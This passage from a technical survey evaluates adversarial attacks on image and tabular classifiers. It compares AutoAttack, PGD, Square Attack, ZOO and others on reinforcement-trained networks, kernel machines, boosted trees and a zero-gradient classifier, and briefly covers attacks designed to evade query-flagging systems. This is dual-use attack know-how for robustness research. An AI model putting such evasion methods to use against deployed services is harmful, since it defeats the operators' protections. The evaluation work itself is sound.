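Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing label-only attacks trigger many flags, which would probably make them ineffective against systems that flag queries. They designed versions that trigger 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer. Some needed only moderately more queries in total, and others far more. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), attacks designed to avoid flags can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. At Clarifai's 2018 price, a million queries cost $2,400, or $24 per flag when spread over a hundred flags.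 *Rewriting the Budget* therefore develops attacks that take into account the price of queries as well as the number of flags.

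## Measured comparisons with gradient-based attacks

An attacker who has a model's weights can run any attack that needs only queries, and can also compute gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that robustness against someone who knows the whole model implies robustness against someone who can only query it, but not the reverse. Their guidelines for testing defences imply that a gradient-free attack should almost always do worse than a gradient-based one on the same model with the same budget. If it does better, something has gone wrong with the gradient-based attack, most likely because of gradient masking.

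The rule applies to attacks that use only the model's outputs. An attack that reads the weights can outperform PGD through better search, as the linear-region attack did when it left 3.2% robust accuracy where PGD had left 53.6%, and as BaB-Attack did on images that hundreds of PGD restarts had failed to break. A better result from a gradient-free attack proves that the gradient attack missed adversarial examples, but a worse result doesn't prove that it found them all, because the gradient-free attack may just be weak.

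### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune attacks for each new defence. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

| Part | Runs per image | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss | 9, each with a different wrong class | 100 steps each |
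| FAB, targeted version | 9, each with a different wrong class | 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD differs from ordinary PGD mainly in how it chooses its step size:

1. Start with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget.
2. Combine 75% of each new gradient step with 25% of the previous move.
3. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. Halve it too if neither the step size nor the best value has changed since then.
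4. After halving, go back to the best point so far.

With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores first and refines later. With cross-entropy as the objective, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD versions on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where an extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best.

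Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 points.

The ensemble includes Square Attack to catch failures of the other three attacks. Against Feature Scattering, a defence with strong label smoothing, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on CIFAR-100. Under the guidelines' rule, a tester should be suspicious of the cross-entropy result. But FAB and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss both beat Square Attack against this defence, so the network's gradients were usable and the problem was the cross-entropy loss.

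Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that AutoAttack has become the standard in benchmarks such as RobustBench, which ranks robust models, but they ran only its first part, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. A published "AutoAttack" result may therefore include no gradient-free test.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, which uses fixed settings, as a minimum test for new defences. This is broadly consistent with the 2019 guidelines, which say that existing attacks with default settings are not enough and that testers should design attacks for the particular defence.

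### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing attacks on a model with an unusual training objective. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards. For each CIFAR-10 image, the network picks one of ten classes, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time uniformly at random. If the pick is correct, training raises the log-probability of that class.

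For any one image, this objective's average update points in the same direction as the cross-entropy update used in ordinary training. The network picks the correct class with probability 0.05 + 0.5p_y, and the average update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by that probability. However, individual updates are noisier than in ordinary training, and images the network gets badly wrong count for less. Training also took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100. Zou and colleagues credit the randomness, but the extra training could also matter.

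The researchers attacked a six-layer network with 250 steps of PGD under an l2 budget of 7.0. Its robust accuracy was 5.00% after ordinary supervised training and 55.77% after reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts gradient attacks by making the gradients smaller and less stable.

Their l∞ results suggest a simpler explanation, that the l2 attack was poor. On a CIFAR-10 image, every change allowed by an l∞ budget of 8/255 also fits within an l2 budget of 2.0. The true robust accuracy at l2 2.0 therefore can't be higher than the accuracy any attack leaves at l∞ 8/255. The table pairs each l∞ budget with the next larger l2 budget Zou and colleagues tested.

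| l∞ budget | Supervised, l∞ PGD | Reinforcement, l∞ PGD | l2 budget that contains it | Supervised, l2 PGD | Reinforcement, l2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 72.98% | 71.88% | 0.5 | 53.86% | 71.17% |
| 4/255 | 47.93% | 49.28% | 1.0 | 25.37% | 70.11% |
| 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |

In the last row, l2 PGD left accuracy at 65.52% on the reinforcement-trained network, although l∞ PGD had already found adversarial examples within the same l2 budget for all but 4.18% of the images. The l2 attack also fell short on the supervised network, by about 14 points. On an ordinary ResNet-18, it left accuracy at 46.08% with a budget of 7.0, a result Zou and colleagues attribute to the architecture. HopSkipJump, using only labels, fooled another CIFAR-10 ResNet with a median l2 change of 0.13.

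The l2 attack may have struggled on the reinforcement-trained network because its steps were too long. Successive gradients had a cosine of about −0.2, so they tended to point in opposing directions, as happens when an attack overshoots. The step length stayed at 0.3 throughout, whereas Auto-PGD would have halved it. Zou and colleagues instead argue that l∞ PGD succeeds because it uses only the sign of the gradient and so discards the information that reinforcement learning disrupts. But l∞ PGD still needs useful signs, and it got them from the same network in only 100 steps. Small gradients shouldn't matter to the l2 attack either, because it rescales each gradient to length 1.

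They also ran AutoAttack on the six-layer CIFAR-10 networks, with and without adversarial training.

| Training | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90.82% | 15.42% | 13.58% | 13.58% | 11.60% |
| Supervised, adversarial | 87.03% | 24.87% | 21.77% | 21.77% | 19.55% |
| Reinforcement | 88.62% | 16.71% | 13.73% | 13.73% | 11.96% |
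| Reinforcement, adversarial | 86.29% | 36.27% | 35.40% | 35.40% | 32.41% |

The columns are probably cumulative, with each attack running only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. FAB's figure matches the one in the column before it to two decimals for all 12 networks on three datasets, which would be unlikely if the attacks had run separately. If the columns are cumulative, Square Attack broke 2 to 3% of the test images after every gradient attack had failed on them, including on the supervised network, but its column doesn't show how it would do alone.

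Zou and colleagues give AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 but don't name the norm. The results are close to those of l∞ PGD at 8/255, so the budget may have been 7/255 under l∞. In that case, the fall from 55.77% under PGD to 16.71% under Auto-PGD reflects a change of norm as well as a better attack.

Transferred examples confirm that the l2 attack on the reinforcement-trained network missed many adversarial examples. Zou and colleagues used the same l2 settings to make examples on the supervised network, and these reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%. The transfer attack therefore did far better than the direct attack, even though it never used the target's gradients. The l∞ results show that those gradients were still useful for attacking the network, although a gap like this would normally suggest gradient masking.

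Adding adversarial training to reinforcement learning seems to help on CIFAR-10. Accuracy after all four attacks was 32.41%, compared with 19.55% for supervised adversarial training, and accuracy on transferred examples was 30.88%. The advantage was only about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 images fell from 58.00% to 45.92%.

### Kernel machines

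A kernel machine scores an input by comparing it with every training example. Its logits are f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K measures similarity and training chooses the weights αᵢ. Yadav and colleagues trained such models with squared error, the hinge loss and cross-entropy, then attacked all of them using cross-entropy as the attack objective. The attacks worked even when the training loss was different. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, PGD cut the accuracy of one model trained with the hinge loss from 90.01% to 4.50% at a budget of 40/255.

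To check for gradient masking, one study compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from random directions. Some of the study's models replace the exact kernel with many random features, wave-like functions of the input. The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels are two formulas for similarity, and KMNIST is a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Model and images | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | SPSA, 8/255 | PGD, 40/255 | SPSA, 40/255 |
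|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel, hinge loss, FashionMNIST | 90.01% | 69.11% | 82.87% | 4.50% | 40.51% |
| Gaussian random features, cross-entropy, FashionMNIST | 89.66% | 42.91% | 49.19% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| Laplacian random features, cross-entropy, KMNIST | 89.43% | 84.62% | 30.12% | 71.15% | 8.07% |

SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except Laplacian random features, where PGD overestimated robust accuracy by more than 54 points at 8/255. This is a clear case of gradient masking in a model that nobody designed as a defence. Yadav and colleagues attribute it to the Cauchy distribution from which the Laplacian version draws its frequencies. This distribution occasionally produces enormous values, and features with those frequencies oscillate extremely fast.

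Small, fast oscillations can give an exact gradient the opposite sign from a function's overall slope. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), is negative at about 47% of points. A central difference with a step of 0.01 always gives a positive slope, between 0.46 and 1.54, because it measures the change over more than one oscillation.

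SPSA's poor results on the other models are weaker evidence against masking than Yadav and colleagues suggest, because each gradient estimate used only 16 random directions, or 32 for the models trained with cross-entropy. On images of 784 pixels, an estimate from 16 directions has an expected error about seven times as long as the gradient. If all the gradient's entries had the same size, only about 56% of the estimated signs would be right. With estimates this inaccurate, SPSA could do worse than PGD even if the model partly masked its gradients.

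Both attacks also used cross-entropy, so an objective that weakened PGD would probably weaken SPSA too. This matters for the paper's larger claim that kernel machines are naturally more robust than neural networks. At 40/255 on KMNIST, a Gaussian kernel model trained with cross-entropy kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Attacking the kernel model with the margin loss, FAB and Square Attack would test that result much better.

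### Boosted trees

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so testers often use attacks that need only the model's outputs. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) show in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* that the choice of attack matters. They tested random forests, which average many trees, and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They used four cybersecurity datasets, one describing phishing web pages and three describing network traffic.

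The attacks could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Rajhans and Khawarev summarise the results as a robustness index, the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 0.3.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
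| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

The small changes ZOO uses to measure slopes rarely cross a tree's threshold, so most of the slopes it measures on XGBoost are zero. A tester who ran only ZOO would therefore conclude that XGBoost is almost perfectly robust. Rajhans and Khawarev describe ZOO's resulting steps as effectively random noise, although a slope of exactly zero has no sign, so ZOO might not move that feature at all. Random steps are a poor test because failures can be very rare among random inputs. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once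 in a billion random trials, so a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The three attacks had different numbers of queries, but that doesn't explain ZOO's failure, because ZOO had more queries than Square Attack on every dataset. On the phishing data, ZOO used 980 queries at each budget and Square Attack used 150. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 made no difference against XGBoost on the phishing data, though it slightly strengthened the attack on the random forest.

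Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that ZOO's failure on XGBoost is intrinsic to piecewise-constant models. They varied how many features and steps ZOO used, but not how far it moved a feature when measuring a slope. A longer move would cross more thresholds and might give ZOO a nonzero slope to follow.

These data also help explain why Square Attack works. Its advantage on images comes partly from changing neighbouring pixels together. Tabular features have no such neighbourhoods, so its success on XGBoost must come mainly from changes large enough to move an input into a different leaf.

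Retraining XGBoost on examples from Square Attack raised its index under that attack on the phishing data from 0.372 to 0.755, while its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. Testing with ZOO alone would have made the model seem slightly less robust after retraining, although it had become much more robust.

All these figures assume that an attacker can change each feature independently. In real network traffic the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so some of the altered records could never occur.

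### A classifier with zero derivative by design

In *Robust and Information-theoretically Safe Bias Classifier against Adversarial Attacks*, Yu and Gao (2021) designed a classifier without a useful gradient. Within each linear region, a ReLU network computes f(z) = Vz + a. Their "bias classifier" discards Vz and chooses the class with the largest entry of a. Since a is constant within a region, its derivative is zero wherever it exists. In the small ReLU network from the previous sections, the margin computed from a alone is 0 when x₂ is below 0.25 and 0.75 when x₂ is above 0.25. The gradient at (1, 0) is zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow, but a single query at (1, 0.3) shows that the margin has risen to 0.75.

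In an ordinary network, the constants alone are a poor predictor of the class, with 15.62% accuracy on MNIST after normal training. Yu and Gao raised this to 99.09% with adversarial training aimed mainly at a. Classifying by Vz alone then gave only 0.28%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the two parts now opposed each other.

Yu and Gao call the classifier safe against gradient-based attacks, in the sense that such an attack gets no more from it than a black-box attack would. This does not establish how well it resists black-box attacks. They describe two attacks, and both use gradients. The original-model attack takes signed steps up the cross-entropy of the full network f and stops when the bias classifier's label changes. The correlation attack exploits the opposition between the two parts. It follows gradients that raise f's logit for the correct class above another class's,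 because this tends to lower the correct class's entry in a.

Both attacks follow the gradients of a related function, so if they failed, that would be weak evidence that the classifier is robust. Square Attack and RayS would test the classifier directly. XGBoost is piecewise constant like this classifier, and Square Attack succeeded on it where small-step estimates failed. If the network has one hidden layer, an attacker who has the weights could also use a mixed-integer program to search for the nearest region with a different label, because a = W₂Db₁ + b₂ is linear in the on/off variables in D.

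To block the original-model attack, Yu and Gao add a random linear term *Rx* to the network. This changes *V* to *V* + *R* but leaves *a* unchanged, so the attacker's gradient points in a random direction while every label stays the same. An attacker who uses only the network's outputs would notice no difference. The defense also works only if the original network stays secret. Under the 2019 guidelines, a secret is acceptable only if the defender can easily replace it and queries can't reveal it, and a trained network is hard to replace.

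### Making the comparison fair

AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD parts together make about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image, while Square Attack makes more passes in total, with 5,000 forward passes. But PGD runs on a private copy of the model, so it sends no queries to a service until the attacker submits the finished image. Someone testing their own model should therefore compare attacks at equal computing time, and someone assessing a service should compare them at equal numbers of queries.

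The norm and ε must also match. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack counts as breaking a defence only if it stays within the limits for which the defence claims robustness. Results under different norms can still show that a test was bad when one perturbation budget contains the other, as with the reinforcement-trained networks.

Poor settings can reverse a ranking. Rajhans and Khawarev found that ten steps of PGD did worse than one step of FGSM on a small neural network. On the UNSW-NB15 data, FGSM left a robustness index of 0.713 and PGD left these:

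| PGD step size | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness index | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.724 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

PGD's small step size is enough to explain why it trails FGSM, although they blame the repeated clipping to the budget. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM uses the whole budget at once. In the table, PGD overtakes FGSM once its steps are long enough to reach the edge of the budget. Run length also matters when comparing output-only attacks. HopSkipJump's runs in the tree experiments were short, so the results probably understate what it can do.

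One run of a smallest-change attack gives a result at every ε, but turning fixed-budget results into distances takes more work. Yadav and colleagues estimated the smallest change for 388 FashionMNIST images by binary search over ε, running a fixed-budget attack at each step. An average or median distance can also hide failures, because there is no distance to include for an image when the attack finds no adversarial example. A fixed-budget evaluation counts that image as robust.

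The attacks should also run on the same images. Rajhans and Khawarev used 300 examples for ZOO and Square Attack but 120 for HopSkipJump, so small differences between HopSkipJump's results and the other two mean little. To estimate robust accuracy, a tester should count an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Averaging the attacks' results would let a weak attack make the model look more robust.

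The table compares the main families of attack on these terms. The figures for the work required are per image and come from tests on different models, so they show only rough scale.

| Attack | What it needs | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Exact gradient of any suitable objective | One forward and one backward pass | Examples that take several steps to reach; anything behind a masked gradient |
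| PGD | Exact gradient of any suitable objective | One forward and one backward pass per step, often 100 steps or more | Examples hidden by a poor objective, a bad step size or masked gradients |
| FAB | Logits and their exact derivatives | One backward pass per rival class at each step, or one in the targeted version | Examples behind masked gradients; some l∞ examples that PGD finds |
| Score-based | Scores for each query | Under 100 queries for random search on an easy task; about 500,000 for ZOO on CIFAR-10 | With small steps, examples on flat, rounded or noisy scores; with random search, many examples on adversarially trained models |
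| Label-only | The top label for each query | A few hundred queries for RayS on an easy task; over a million for the Boundary Attack | Targeted examples without a good starting image; thin regions of wrong labels; examples behind noisy labels |
| Weight-based | Architecture, weights and a piecewise-linear or tree model | About 18 minutes for the linear-region attack on CIFAR-10; up to an hour for BaB-Attack | Examples in regions it has no time to search |
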